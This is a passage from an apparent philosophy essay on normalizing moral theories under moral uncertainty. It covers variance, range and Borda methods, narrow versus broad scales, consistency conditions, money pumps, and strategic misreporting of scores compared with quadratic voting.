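A Pareto distribution shows how rare. Suppose every option has a value of at least 1, and options worth more than $x$ have a total weight of $x^{-\alpha}$. The mean is finite only if $\alpha$ is above 1. The variance is finite only if $\alpha$ is above 2, and it is then

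$$\sigma^2=\frac{\alpha}{(\alpha-1)^2(\alpha-2)}.$$

For the variance to exist, options worth more than $10x$ must be over a hundred times rarer than options worth more than $x$. Even then, the variance can be very sensitive to $\alpha$. The standard deviation is about 1.5 if $\alpha$ is 2.5, but about 14 if $\alpha$ is 2.01, so the theory has about nine times as much influence over ordinary decisions in the first case as in the second. Probably no one could estimate the weight of extreme options accurately enough to tell the two cases apart.

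If $\alpha$ is 1.5, the variance is infinite, and ignoring the most extreme options doesn't help much because the result depends on the cutoff. Leaving out options worth more than a million gives a standard deviation of about 55. Moving the cutoff to a trillion raises it to about 1,730, which divides the theory's influence by about 32, although the added options have a combined weight of only one in a billion. As the cutoff rises further, the theory's influence on ordinary decisions approaches zero, even if the agent is almost certain that the theory is true, which should not happen under a rule meant to give theories equal influence.

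The median deviation and the mean difference need only a finite mean, so they still work here, but they also fail if $\alpha$ is 1 or less. Tarsney sees no obvious way to extend equal variance to theories without a defined variance. He thinks the problem is unlikely to arise when the agent normalizes over the options in one decision, but perhaps inevitable when she normalizes over all possible decisions.

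### Theories that only rank options

A theory that ranks options without measuring the gaps between them has no choice-worthiness values from which to compute a variance, so MacAskill and colleagues use Borda scores instead. When a measure assigns weights to the options, an option's Borda score on a theory is the total weight of the options ranked below it minus the total weight of those ranked above it. The agent then rescales the scores to have the same variance as the values of her other theories. MacAskill and colleagues stress that the scores don't represent choice-worthiness and endorse this method only tentatively.

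They apply Borda scores to a trolley case, in which a runaway train is heading for five people. A bystander can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train toward one person, or push a large man in front of it. The table gives the Borda scores as simple counts, which are proportional to the weighted scores when all three options have equal weight.

| Theory | Credence | Do nothing | Flick the switch | Push the man |
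|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 40% | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Simple Kantianism | 30% | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Sophisticated Kantianism | 30% | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Expected score | | 0.4 | **0.5** | −0.9 |
| Expected score, equal variances | | **0.30** | 0.28 | −0.58 |

Flicking the switch has the highest expected score. If the switch can go left or right and the bystander counts these as separate options, doing nothing scores higher instead, by 0.6 to 0.5. Weights fix this, as they did for D.

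However, equalizing the variances changes the verdict even on the original list, as the last row shows. Simple Kantianism treats flicking and pushing as equally wrong, and this tie lowers the variance of its scores to 2, compared with 2.67 for each of the other theories. Rescaling therefore increases its influence by about 15%, which is enough to make doing nothing the winning option. MacAskill and colleagues accept that equal variance gives more influence to theories with ties, because they think variance is the best measure of equal say.

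Tarsney shows how large this effect can become with an example in which an agent has a million options and credence in ten theories that only rank them. All ten theories agree that a hundred of the options are better than the rest. Nine of them also rank the 999,900 bad options in a strict order, while the tenth is indifferent among them. The standard deviation of the scores is about 577,000 on each of the nine and about 10,000 on the tenth. Relative to its credence, the tenth theory therefore has about 58 times as much influence as each of the others over the choice among the hundred good options, only because it does not distinguish between options nobody would choose.

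Tarsney goes too far in concluding that the theory's top-ranked option is guaranteed to win even if the agent has only 1% credence in the theory, because the other nine theories can outweigh it if they agree. But it is still a problem that a theory with 1% credence has more than half as much influence as all the others together.

A measure can remove most of this advantage. If the hundred good options share half of the total weight equally, and the bad options share the other half, the tenth theory has only about 7% more influence than its credence warrants. But the agent has to look at how her theories rank the options to choose those weights. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, takes this approach to voting. He observes that Borda is implausibly sensitive to near-duplicates and to options that everyone considers worse than some other option, and makes the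 result reliable by letting the weights depend on the voters' preferences. The measure is then no longer neutral, because the agent can't fix it before she knows which theories she is comparing.

Reducing every theory to a ranking is simpler but throws away information. In another of Tarsney's examples, an agent has equal credence in three theories and faces three decisions, each between two options. In every decision, one option is better by 1 on two of the theories and the other is better by 10 on the third, with a different theory as the exception each time. Following the majority gives each theory a total of 2, while choosing the other option each time gives each theory 10. If she relies on rankings alone, she therefore makes a series of choices that is worse on every theory she takes seriously. Using the numbers avoids this, provided she keeps the same scale across decisions.

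Borda scores don't solve the problem for every kind of theory, either. Some theories assign values with several dimensions, some assign infinite values, and others may rank options in a circle. Tarsney doubts that one general method could turn all of these into numbers.

### Normalizing comparable theories as a block

Theories that share a unit should keep it when the agent normalizes them against the rest. MacAskill and colleagues propose treating such theories as a block and setting the variance of the whole block equal to that of each theory outside it.

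The humans-only and all-creatures theories from the earlier table can form such a block. Across the table's three outcomes, their variances are about 2,222 and 46,667. If the agent has equal credence in both, the average variance is 24,444, which gives a standard deviation of about 156. She divides both theories' values by 156, so a human life still has the same value on both theories.

This calculation averages the two theories' variances. Taking the variance of all their values pooled together would be a mistake if the theories share a unit but not a zero point. Adding 1,000 to every value on the all-creatures theory changes nothing relevant to a decision, but it would raise the pooled standard deviation from 170 to 588 and cut the block's influence by about 70%. Averaging the variances avoids this because each theory's values are measured from that theory's own mean.

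The average also needs weights for the theories. Tarsney uses the agent's credences, because a block may contain infinitely many theories and weighting them all equally seems unworkable. The block's scale therefore changes whenever her confidence in one of its theories changes. If she moved from equal credence to 90% credence in the humans-only theory, the standard deviation would fall from 156 to about 82, and a human life would count for nearly twice as much against the theories outside the block.

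### Losing confidence in a view can help the option it favors

If an agent's best option is also the best option on some theory, becoming more confident in that theory shouldn't make her switch to a different option. MacAskill and colleagues call this condition Updating Consistency. They use it, with an example involving three theories, to reject a procedure that first combines comparable theories into a single ranking and then combines that ranking with the theories that only rank options.

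| Theory | Credence | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 4/9 | best | middle | worst |
| T2 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| T3 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

T2 and T3 share a scale. Combined, they give A an expected value of 8, B 10 and C 12. They have 5/9 of the credence between them, so C wins. Suppose the agent then rules out T2 and keeps the ratio between her other credences, which leaves her with 4/7 in T1 and 3/7 in T3. A now wins, even though she has lost confidence in a theory on which A is best. This happens because T2 and T3 nearly cancel out, but the second step gives the slight advantage they give C the full weight of their combined credence.

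The block method avoids this result. It keeps the gap of 20 between A and C on both T2 and T3 and scales T1's Borda scores to match. A's lead over C is then $4/9+2/9-3/9=1/3$ of that gap. After the agent rules out T2, which favors A, the lead shrinks to $4/7-3/7=1/7$ of the gap, as it should, but A still wins.

Tarsney found that the problem returns when the agent is also unsure about the facts. In his version, T1 values A, B and C at 20, 10 and 0. The last two rows of the table now belong to a single theory whose values depend on an unknown fact. The agent has 2/9 credence that this theory is true and the fact favors A, and 3/9 that the theory is true and the fact favors C. If she works out the theory's expected values first, she again gets 8, 10 and 12. Normalization then scales these up to match T1's variance, and C wins. If she rules out the possibility that the fact favors A, the credence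 supporting C drops from 5/9 to 3/7 and A wins.

The example works only if her moral and factual beliefs depend on each other. If they were independent, learning the fact would leave her credence in T1 at 4/9, and C would win both times. Tarsney regards such dependence as unusual but entirely possible.

MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reply that the agent should average over moral and factual possibilities together. On this approach, she should normalize the values that the theory gives to definite outcomes, not its expected values. The three rows then combine as they did under the block method, and A wins both before and after.

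The reply is a problem for theories with their own rules about risk, because averaging everything together replaces those rules with expected value. Such a theory might rank options by their worst possible results, or permit an act whenever it would probably not violate a prohibition, like David's rule for killing a possible attacker. MacAskill and colleagues accept this consequence. On their view, rules for handling uncertainty belong to rationality, and a person's doubts about rationality do not change what is rational for her to do.

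Tarsney argues that the reply is also insufficient. The agent can't normalize each combination of theory and fact separately, because the importance of pleasure according to a single theory would then depend on whether it rains tomorrow. She has to normalize the combinations together as a block, and normalizing in blocks violates Updating Consistency even when the facts are certain. In his example, theories X and Y share a scale and Z is incomparable with both.

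| Theory | Credence | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 30% | 1 | 0 | −1,000,000,000 |
| Y | 40% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The penalty of a billion for R on theory X gives the block a standard deviation of about 300 million. After normalization, the gap between P and Q on X and Y is almost zero, so Q wins even though the agent has 70% credence in theories that favor P. If she rules out X, the block contains only Y, with a credence of 4/7 against 3/7 for Z, and P wins. Losing confidence in a theory has again helped the option it favors. With equal weights on the options, a penalty of 3 is enough to produce the same reversal.

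Tarsney concludes that probably no plausible rule can satisfy the condition. He therefore tentatively defends combining theories in stages, the approach that MacAskill and colleagues rejected. An agent would first combine theories that require the same method, such as comparable theories with numerical values, and then combine the results using only the information that all theories provide. This avoids inventing numbers for theories that have none, but the last stage leaves out how strongly each group favors its preferred option.

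Tarsney thinks the only escape for those who want to put all theories on numerical scales is to compare them without any statistics. There seems to be another, which is to keep the scale fixed by computing the variance of each block from the agent's prior credences in the theories instead of her present ones. On a fixed scale, raising her credence in a theory replaces her old expected values with a mixture of those values and the theory's own. An option that is best on both is also best on the mixture, so the condition can fail only if the scale changes. But in Tarsney's example, Q would then still win after she ruled out X, because X would continue to leave Y with almost no influence even though she no longer believes it.

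## One decision at a time or all possible decisions

An agent who puts moral theories on a common scale can work out a new scale for each decision, as Lockhart's rule requires, or use one scale for every decision she might face. Philosophers, following Amartya Sen, call these narrow and broad normalization.

A narrow method computes its statistic over only the options in the present decision. Broad normalization has two versions. MacAskill and colleagues pool all conceivable options and compute the statistic over the pool. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord instead compute the statistic within each decision the agent might face and average the results, weighted by her prior probability of facing each decision. They object to pooling because, on many moral views, an option's choice-worthiness depends on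 which alternatives are available, so it has no single value to put into the pool.

The two versions can differ greatly. Suppose an agent is equally likely to face either of two decisions, and a theory values the options at 0 and 2 in the first and at 100 and 102 in the second. The variance within each decision is 1, so a gap of 2 is two standard deviations. The variance of the four pooled values is 2,501, so the same gap is only 0.04 standard deviations. The pooled variance mostly measures the difference between the two decisions, and the agent never chooses between them, so averaging the variance within decisions seems the better definition.

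### With two options, narrow methods only count credence

If a decision has two options, a theory's range is the gap between the values it assigns them, its standard deviation is half that gap, and the other four statistics are also fixed fractions of it. Dividing by any of these statistics makes the gap the same size for every theory. The theories then differ only in which option they favor, so the agent chooses the option favored by the theories in which she has more total credence.

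Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use this fact to prove that every narrow method can produce cycles. Their example has three theories and three options.

| Option | R (credence 40%) | S (30%) | T (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | **1.1** |

If only A and B are available, R and T favor B, so B wins by 70% to 30%. R and S favor C over B, so C beats B by the same margin. But S and T favor A over C, so A beats C by 60% to 40%. The agent therefore chooses B over A, C over B and A over C.

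When all three options are available, the theories need no rescaling, because each assigns the values 0, 1 and 2 once, and C wins. If B becomes unavailable, the agent switches from C to A, even though she wasn't going to choose B. This happens because, with B gone, narrow normalization shrinks the gap between A and C on R from 2 to 1, the same as on S and T.

A broad scale avoids both results. If the agent is equally likely to face each of the three pairs, every theory's gaps are 1, 1 and 2, so again no theory needs rescaling. She then ranks C above B and B above A whichever options are available.

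Narrow methods violate a condition that MacAskill and colleagues call Contraction Consistency. It says that removing options from a decision, while keeping all the best ones, should leave the same options best. They illustrate the violation with Jason, a manager choosing among three applicants for a job. A is a single mother with no other prospects, B is the best qualified, and C comes from a poor background but has other offers. Jason has 30% credence in a virtue theory that ranks them A, B, C, 30% in a non-consequentialist theory that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% in a consequentialist theory that ranks them C, A, B. Under the Borda rule he should hire C, but if A withdraws he should hire B, because the theories that rank B above C have 60% of his credence.

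### Why two works of 2020 disagree

MacAskill and Ord helped write both the paper and the book, which appeared in the same year and reach opposite conclusions. In the paper, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer broad normalization. They count the cycles as a reason to reject narrow methods, though not a decisive one. Their weightier objection is that narrow methods make every decision equally important on every theory that isn't indifferent. Whether to tell a lie might matter little on utilitarianism and a great deal on Kantianism, while another decision might matter more on utilitarianism, and narrow methods can't represent these differences.

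In the book, MacAskill and colleagues tentatively prefer narrow normalization, partly because people can use it. An agent can at least roughly list the options in front of her. She would need to know where each option falls among all possible options to apply a broad method, and it is hard to see how she could find out.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues anticipate this objection. They say they are looking for a criterion for what is correct to do under moral uncertainty, and that the procedure people should try to follow is a separate question. This would be a good answer if normalization revealed how theories really compare. It is weaker for someone who normalizes only because her theories have no common unit and she has to decide anyway, since a scale that nobody can work out doesn't help her.

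MacAskill and colleagues answer the argument about stakes as they answer the charge of unfairness to theories. They reply that when theories are incomparable, there is no true comparison between them to misrepresent. For the same reason, they deny that it is inconsistent to give A and B equal gaps in one decision and unequal gaps in the next.

That reply covers a single decision, but not a change from one decision to another. Suppose an agent has 51% credence in a ban on lying and 49% in utilitarianism. On Monday a lie would save one life, and on Tuesday an equally serious lie would save a million. Under utilitarianism, the stakes are a million times higher on Tuesday, while under the ban they are the same on both days. So whatever the exchange rate between the theories, even if it is only a convention, the stakes under utilitarianism have risen a millionfold relative to those under the ban.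 A narrow method doesn't account for this change and forbids both lies.

### Exploiting a cyclic chooser

A traditional argument against cyclic choice is that someone could use the chooser as a "money pump" by offering her a series of trades that she accepts but that leaves her worse off. Suppose the agent with credence in R, S and T starts with A. She would trade A for B, B for C, and C for A−, an option that every theory values at 0.1 less than A.

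If she can foresee the offers, she will keep B. She knows that she would trade C for A−, so accepting C would leave her with A−, and R and T rank B above A−.

This foresight does not protect her against a different series of offers. First she can take A− or wait. If she waits, she can take C or wait again, and if she waits twice, she can choose between A and B. Reasoning backward, she knows that she would choose B at the end, so at the second stage she would take C. At the first stage she is therefore choosing between A− and C, and she takes A−, even though she could have had A by waiting twice.

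MacAskill and colleagues consider money-pump arguments dubious, citing Arif Ahmed's 2017 argument that people with cyclic preferences are not vulnerable to money pumps. Gustafsson disagrees in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022). He describes Ahmed's defense as self-regulation and replies that a very minimal form of backward induction defeats it, citing his 2020 paper with Wlodek Rabinowicz.

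An agent could avoid the second pump by refusing to take A− while she can still get A. But she would then be following a rule about plans that overrides narrow normalization at the first stage. If she needs such a rule, she can't work out how to act over time from normalization alone.

Another reason to want Contraction Consistency comes from elections, where violations let people gain by voting tactically. MacAskill and colleagues dismiss this reason because moral theories, unlike voters, can't misrepresent their rankings.

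### Incomparability that spreads

The book's other argument for narrow methods concerns theories on which some values are incomparable. In mild cases, people can still make some trade-offs. For example, someone might have reason to become an outstanding clarinetist instead of a mediocre philosopher, even if neither career is better when she would excel at both. In radical cases, an option that does better on one value and worse on another is never better, worse or equal overall.

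MacAskill and colleagues first consider a rule that works well for mild cases. Under this rule, one option is more appropriate than another only if it has higher expected choice-worthiness on every completion of a theory. A completion fills in all the theory's missing comparisons without changing the ones it already makes.

Radical theories make this rule useless. Suppose someone is 99.99% certain of utilitarianism and has 0.01% credence in a theory on which one person's welfare is never comparable with another's. She can save a hundred lives, prevent a different person's headache, or do nothing.

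| Option | Utilitarianism | One completion of the radical theory | A completion after narrow scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a hundred lives | 1,000,000 | 1 | just above 0 |
| Prevent a headache | 1 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the first completion, preventing the headache has an advantage of about 100 million in expected value, compared with about 1 million for saving the lives. Saving the lives comes out ahead on other completions, so the rule doesn't settle which to choose. Most important decisions involve trade-offs between people, so the tiny credence leaves her without guidance in almost all of them. MacAskill and colleagues call this infectious incomparability.

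Their solution is to treat each completion as incomparable with utilitarianism and normalize the two within the decision. The last column shows the completion that disagrees most strongly with utilitarianism. Dividing the utilitarian values by a million gives 1, almost 0, and 0, so both theories have a variance of about 2/9 and the gap between the lives and the headache is about the same in both. Saving the lives is then the best option on every completion because utilitarianism has nearly all the credence.

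They hold that broad methods offer no comparably principled solution, apparently because a completion can concentrate its disagreement on a few decisions. It might give nearly all the weight to the person with the headache and be almost indifferent whenever he is unaffected. Suppose that decisions affecting him have a total prior probability of one in a trillion, and that each has the same gap in value between its two options. Equal variance across all decisions then allows that gap to reach 2 million standard deviations. Even at 0.01% credence, the completion outweighs the hundred lives unless saving them is worth more than about 200 standard deviations under utilitarianism.

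Narrow methods don't always prevent the problem, however. Suppose the agent also has the option of killing more than about a million people for no benefit. That option is so bad according to utilitarianism that it widens the theory's range, and after scaling, the gap between the lives and the headache is less than a ten-thousandth of the gap between the best and worst options. A completion of the radical theory can treat the killing as only slightly worse than doing nothing, so the gap between the lives and the headache stays large on that completion. The headache then wins on that completion, and an option the agent would never choose again leaves her without a verdict.

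The book also reports a different objection, from Tarsney. Suppose that on one theory only pleasure has value, while on another both pleasure and beauty have value but are incomparable. Intuitively the two theories agree about pleasure, yet normalizing them as incomparable theories ignores this agreement. MacAskill and colleagues are not convinced that this is wrong, but for anyone who is, they suggest normalizing pleasure against beauty within the second theory, which leaves pleasure as a unit that both theories share.

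### Choices that are worse on every theory

A stronger argument against narrow methods is that they can lead to a plan with lower expected value than an available alternative on every theory the agent takes seriously. This argument does not require cycles or anyone trying to exploit the agent. In 2014, Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory, the policy of following the theory in which one has most credence, but Gustafsson later rejected it for this reason. He argues that variance normalization, range normalization and the Borda rule have the same defect when the agent applies them within each decision.

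His case begins with an agent who has 50% credence in each of two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but she doesn't know which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory to, say, 60%, and she will then face a choice that depends on which theory the argument favored.

| Theory the argument favors | Credence in T1 and T2 afterward | Going up | Going down |
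|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 60% and 40% | 5 on T1, 1 on T2 | 4 on both |
| T2 | 40% and 60% | 1 on T1, 5 on T2 | 4 on both |

1. Each choice has only two options, so a narrow method counts credence. The agent goes up in both cases, because the theory that favors going up has 60% of her credence.
2. Before she reads the paper, the probability that the argument favors T1 and T1 is true is $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. Her credence in T1 is 0.5, so if T1 is true, the probability that the argument favors it is $0.3/0.5=0.6$.
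3. If T1 is true, the plan of always going up therefore has an expected value of $0.6\times5+0.4\times1=3.4$, and the plan of always going down has an expected value of 4.
4. The calculation for T2 is the same with the cases reversed, so always going down is also better on T2.

More generally, if reading the paper shifts her credence by $\epsilon$, always going up has an expected value of $3+4\epsilon$ on each theory, which is less than the 4 from always going down whenever $\epsilon$ is less than 1/4. The argument never compares a unit of T1 with a unit of T2, so a skeptic about intertheoretic comparison can't reject it for doing so. If all of T2's values were a thousand times as large, the comparison on T2 with $\epsilon = 0.1$ would be 3,400 against 4,000, and always going down would still be better.

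The plan fails because the agent follows each theory when little is at stake according to it. When T1 has more credence, the agent's choice is better by 1 according to T1 but worse by 3 according to T2, and when T2 has more credence the reverse happens. Giving up these small gains to avoid the larger losses would be better according to both theories, but the agent can't identify that trade with a method that resets the scale for each decision.

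Someone might object to step 2 because the agent thinks the argument is equally likely to favor either theory. Gustafsson considers using that unconditional 50% even when calculating what happens if T1 is true. He rejects this because it would imply that ordinary expected-value reasoning is wrong where units are comparable. Suppose going up is worth 5 on the favored theory and 1 on the other, going down is worth 2 and 6, and reading the paper raises her credence in the favored theory to 75%. Expected value then recommends going up whichever theory the paper favors, by 4 to 3. With the unconditional 50%, always going up would appear worse than always going down on both theories, by 3 to 4.

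It is also odd that the choice the agent faces depends on which theory the argument favors. This matters because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues assume that an agent's credences about her options are independent of her credences in theories. Gustafsson removes the connection in a longer version, where a coin toss unrelated to the argument determines which of two choices she faces. Going up is worth 7 on T1 and 1 on T2 in one choice, and the reverse in the other. Going down is always worth 6 on both theories. A narrow method follows whichever theory has more credence, which gives an expected value of $5+3\epsilon$ on each theory. Always going down gives 6, so the narrow method does worse on both theories if $\epsilon$ is less than 1/3.

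The agent could avoid the loss by making a plan before reading the paper and sticking to it. Gustafsson answers that the agent would then be ignoring new moral evidence, and that nothing makes the moment of planning more important than later ones. Normalizing over all the plans available at the start has a similar problem. If the argument favored T1, what the agent ought to do would still depend on options she would have had if it had favored T2, even though she could no longer choose them.

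Narrow methods can lead to a sequence of choices that is worse on every theory even when credences stay the same. In Tarsney's example from the previous section, every narrow method follows the majority in each of the three two-option decisions, and the result is worse on all three theories. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sepielli had already argued in 2013 that Lockhart's narrow rule can lead to such sequences.

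### Whether a broad scale escapes

Gustafsson acknowledges that maximizing expected choice-worthiness avoids these plans as long as the exchange rates between theories stay the same, even if they are arbitrary. To see why, let $p_i$ be the agent's credence in theory $T_i$ at the start, $k_i$ its fixed scaling factor, and $E_i(\pi)$ the expected value of plan $\pi$ if $T_i$ is true. The expected choice-worthiness of the plan is

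$$\sum_i p_i\,k_i\,E_i(\pi).$$

If one plan is worse than another on every theory, its sum is smaller because every term is smaller. An agent who updates her credences in the standard way and keeps the same scaling factors will make the later choices that maximize this sum, so she never follows the worse plan.

Suppose a unit of T2 is worth $k$ units of T1 in the first version of the case. After the argument favors T1, the agent goes up only if $0.6\times1$ is more than $0.4\times3k$, so $k$ must be below 0.5. After it favors T2, she goes up only if $0.6k$ is more than $0.4\times3$, so $k$ must be above 2. No single value of $k$ makes her go up both times. The narrow method makes her do so only because it sets $k$ at 1/3 in the first situation and 3 in the second.

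Broad normalization with fixed priors therefore passes the test. If those priors treat the two theories symmetrically, $k$ is 1 and she goes down both times. With lopsided priors, she might follow T1 throughout or T2 throughout, but neither plan is worse on both theories than going down both times.

The protection disappears if learning changes the scale. Gustafsson points out that an agent who weights options by her current credence that they are available is in effect normalizing over the available ones again. A related problem arises if she weights the theories in a block by her current credences in them. If the rate changes depending on which theory the evidence favors, a case like Gustafsson's is possible, although a small change produces one only when the gains and losses nearly balance.

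Gustafsson also objects to priors themselves. He finds it implausible that what a conscientious person should do now depends on the priors she had in the past, and he cites Marcus Pivato's complaint that MacAskill and colleagues neither motivate nor justify their measure over options. These are serious objections to the claim that a broad scale is correct, but they are less damaging to someone who only wants a constant rate, because Gustafsson himself concludes that maximizing expected value with partly arbitrary comparisons might be the best approach available. He also leaves open the possibility that rationality requires certainty about morality, which would offer little guidance to people who are uncertain.

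If any constant rate avoids the worst plans, an agent doesn't need to survey all possible decisions. She could list a thousand typical ones, normalize over them once, and keep the result. This is much easier to apply than a fully broad method, and it limits how far incomparability can spread. If the list contains $N$ equally weighted decisions with two options each, a completion that concentrates all its disagreement on one of them can create a gap of at most $2\sqrt N$ standard deviations. With a thousand decisions the limit is about 63, so a radical theory with 0.01% credence can overturn only utilitarian preferences smaller than about 0.006 standard deviations. The limit doesn't apply to decisions missing from the list. If she adds them later, the scale changes, and she may again follow a plan that is worse on every theory.

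## Misreported values and planted options

A common scale, whether it covers one decision or many, depends on the values the theories assign and on the list of options. Someone who wants a particular result can therefore change the scale by misreporting a theory's values or by adding an option that nobody will choose.

An advocate can't gain influence for her theory simply by multiplying all its values by ten. The theory's range and standard deviation also grow tenfold, so normalization cancels the exaggeration. To gain influence, she has to misreport the relative sizes of the gaps between the options' values.

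### Who supplies the numbers

In Jason's hiring decision from the previous section, the Borda rule favors C, but the virtue theory ranks A first, B second and C last. A supporter of that theory could get her second choice hired instead of her last by telling Jason that the theory ranks the applicants B, A, C. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second, B would then beat C by 1.2 to 1.1. Equalizing the variance wouldn't prevent this, because the false ranking has the same variance as the true one.

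MacAskill and colleagues again reply that theories aren't agents and can't misrepresent their rankings. A person deliberating alone who misstates a theory's ranking deceives only herself. For the same reason, they give no weight to a standard argument for Condorcet methods, the voting rules that elect any candidate who would beat each of the others one on one. The argument is that these methods give voters few opportunities to gain by lying.

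The reply is correct for one person's deliberation, but it fails when the values come from people who care about the result. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes the same methods for people's utilities, which people can lie about. More speculatively, it suggests that a government choosing among development programs could use them to weigh goods that have no common measure, such as wellbeing and the environment. If a finance ministry scores the programs for wellbeing and an environment ministry scores them for environmental impact, each can gain by distorting its scores. A person who asks a Kantian friend and a utilitarian friend to score her options has the same problem if each friend wants their preferred option chosen.

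### The best report under each limit

How much someone gains by lying depends on which statistic the rule holds fixed. A voter has true values $v_1,\dots,v_n$ with mean $m$ and reports the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$. Her scores are small compared with everyone else's combined, so they matter only when two options are nearly tied. She considers every pair equally likely to be nearly tied.

The chance that her report lifts option $i$ above option $j$ is then proportional to $r_i-r_j$, and she gains $v_i-v_j$ if it does. If she scores $j$ higher instead, both signs change and the same product applies. Adding up the pairs gives

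$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(v_i-v_j)=n\sum_i r_i\,(v_i-m).$$

Each extra point she gives an option is therefore worth an amount proportional to how far that option is above the mean. Without a limit on her scores, she could always gain by exaggerating more, so her best report depends on the limit.

- **Sum of squares.** If $\sum_i r_i^2$ can't exceed a fixed budget, raising a score costs more the higher it already is. The marginal cost is $2r_i$ and the marginal gain is proportional to $v_i-m$. She does best when the two are in the same ratio for every option, which makes her scores proportional to her true distances from the mean.
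- **Range.** If every score must lie between 0 and 10, she can set each one separately. She gives 10 to every option above her mean and 0 to every option below it.
- **Sum of absolute values.** If $\sum_i |r_i|$ can't exceed a fixed budget, a point costs the same wherever she puts it. She puts the whole budget on the option farthest from her mean, as a positive score if she likes it and a negative one if she doesn't.

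The table shows the best reports for a voter who values four options at 10, 7, 4 and 3.

| Option | True value | Distance from mean | Squares sum to 30 | Scores from 0 to 10 | Absolute values sum to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| C | 4 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Under the range limit, her extreme report gains about 17% more than an honest one stretched to fill the scale. Under the limit on absolute values, putting everything on A gains 33% more than an honest report. Under the limit on the sum of squares, an honest report gains the most, and scoring A and B equally high and C and D equally low, with the same variance, would gain her about 9% less.

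Three of the limits correspond to statistics used to normalize theories. Variance normalization fixes the sum of squares, range normalization fixes the range, and normalizing by the median deviation fixes the sum of absolute values around the median. A voter can also gain by lying under the mean absolute difference, though less. In this example, the voter gains 7% by giving A a high score and the other three options the same low score.

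A limit on variance is the only smooth limit that always makes honesty best when there are three or more options. Plotted as points, measured from their means, the permitted reports fill a region around the origin. The best report is where the boundary is perpendicular to the direction of the true values. Honesty is always best only if that point lies in the direction of the true values, whatever they are. The boundary must therefore be perpendicular to every line from the origin, which is true only of a sphere centred there. This gives a reason for squaring that the geometric argument for equal say lacked, but it applies only when someone might lie.

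Besides being unfair to honest voters, a range limit loses information when everyone reports strategically. The person adding up the scores then learns only which options each voter puts above her average. In the table, B is barely better than average but gets the same score as A, so the scores no longer measure the differences they were meant to measure.

### Square roots and quadratic voting

Economists have used a sum-of-squares limit to give people a reason to report honestly. In *A Mechanism for Selecting Public Goods When Preferences Must Be Elicited*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1980) consider a group deciding how much of several public goods, such as parks and libraries, to provide. Each person's taxes depend on the final decision, not on what she says she wants, so the group can't keep people honest by charging them for their reports.

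1. An organizer announces a tentative level for each good.
2. Each person divides a fixed stock of influence points among the goods and asks for more or less of each.
3. The number of votes she gets on a good is the square root of the points she spends on it.
4. If the votes for more and for less cancel on every good, the tentative decision becomes final.

The square root makes a person's votes proportional to how much she cares about each good. Suppose she has 100 points, and a small increase in parks is worth three times as much to her as a small increase in libraries. If she spends $a$ points on parks and the rest on libraries, she maximizes $3\sqrt a+\sqrt{100-a}$, which gives $a=90$. She then casts about 9.5 votes for parks and 3.2 for libraries, a ratio of three to one. If each point counted as one vote, she would spend all 100 on parks, and the organizer would learn only which good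 she cared about most.

Proportional votes also make the outcome efficient. When the votes on every good cancel out, some weighted sum of everyone's marginal values is zero for every good, so no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Hylland and Zeckhauser show that the square root is essentially the only rule for converting points into votes that achieves this. Since points are the squares of votes, a fixed stock of points limits the sum of a voter's squared votes.

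Quadratic voting extends this pricing to yes-or-no questions, with $n$ votes on a question costing $n^2$ credits. A voter who thinks each vote raises her side's chance of winning by $q$, and who values winning at $u$ credits, maximizes $qun-n^2$ and buys $qu/2$ votes. If everyone has the same $q$, each person's votes are proportional to how much she values winning. Tideman and Plassmann (2016) trace the idea back through the square-root scheme to the economist William Vickrey's second-price auction, in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. They argue that all these mechanisms rest on the principle that an efficient process must make people bear the marginal costs of their actions.

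Variance normalization gives each theory the equivalent of a fixed stock of credits to spend on the options, and MEC then multiplies the resulting votes, not the credits, by the agent's credence. If credits were instead proportional to credence, a theory with 40% credence and 40 credits could cast 6.3 votes for one option, while two identical versions of it, with 20% credence and 20 credits each, could cast 8.9 between them. Multiplying the votes by credence removes this reward for splitting a theory in two. When people vote with equal credits per head, a person can still gain by registering under two names.

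### When honesty stops paying

The argument for honest reporting assumes that a voter can't tell which options will nearly tie. Suppose the voter with values of 10, 7, 4 and 3 learns that a near tie between B and C is ten times as likely as a near tie between any other pair. Her best score for each option is then proportional to the sum of its value gaps with the others, with the gap between B and C counted ten times.

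| Option | True value | Honest report | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 16 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 31 |
| C | 4 | −8 | −35 |
| D | 3 | −12 | −12 |

She now scores B above her favorite and C below the option she likes least. The table omits the scaling factor that would bring each report within the budget, since scaling doesn't change the proportions. In quadratic voting, a person who expects a landslide on one question and a close result on another should likewise use more of her voting credits on the close one, even if she cares about both equally.

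Small groups are also vulnerable to misreporting, because each person can noticeably move the outcome and may know what the others want. One of Hylland and Zeckhauser's examples has two goods and three people with equal influence, whose ideal levels are (1, 1), (1, 10) and (10, 1). Each person wants the outcome to be as close as possible to her ideal. If all three are honest, the outcome is about (2.90, 2.90), which is 7.35 from the third person's ideal. If she knows the other two ideals, she can claim that hers is (10, 2.36). The outcome then moves to about (3.25, 3.62), which is slightly closer to her true ideal, at a distance of 7.24.

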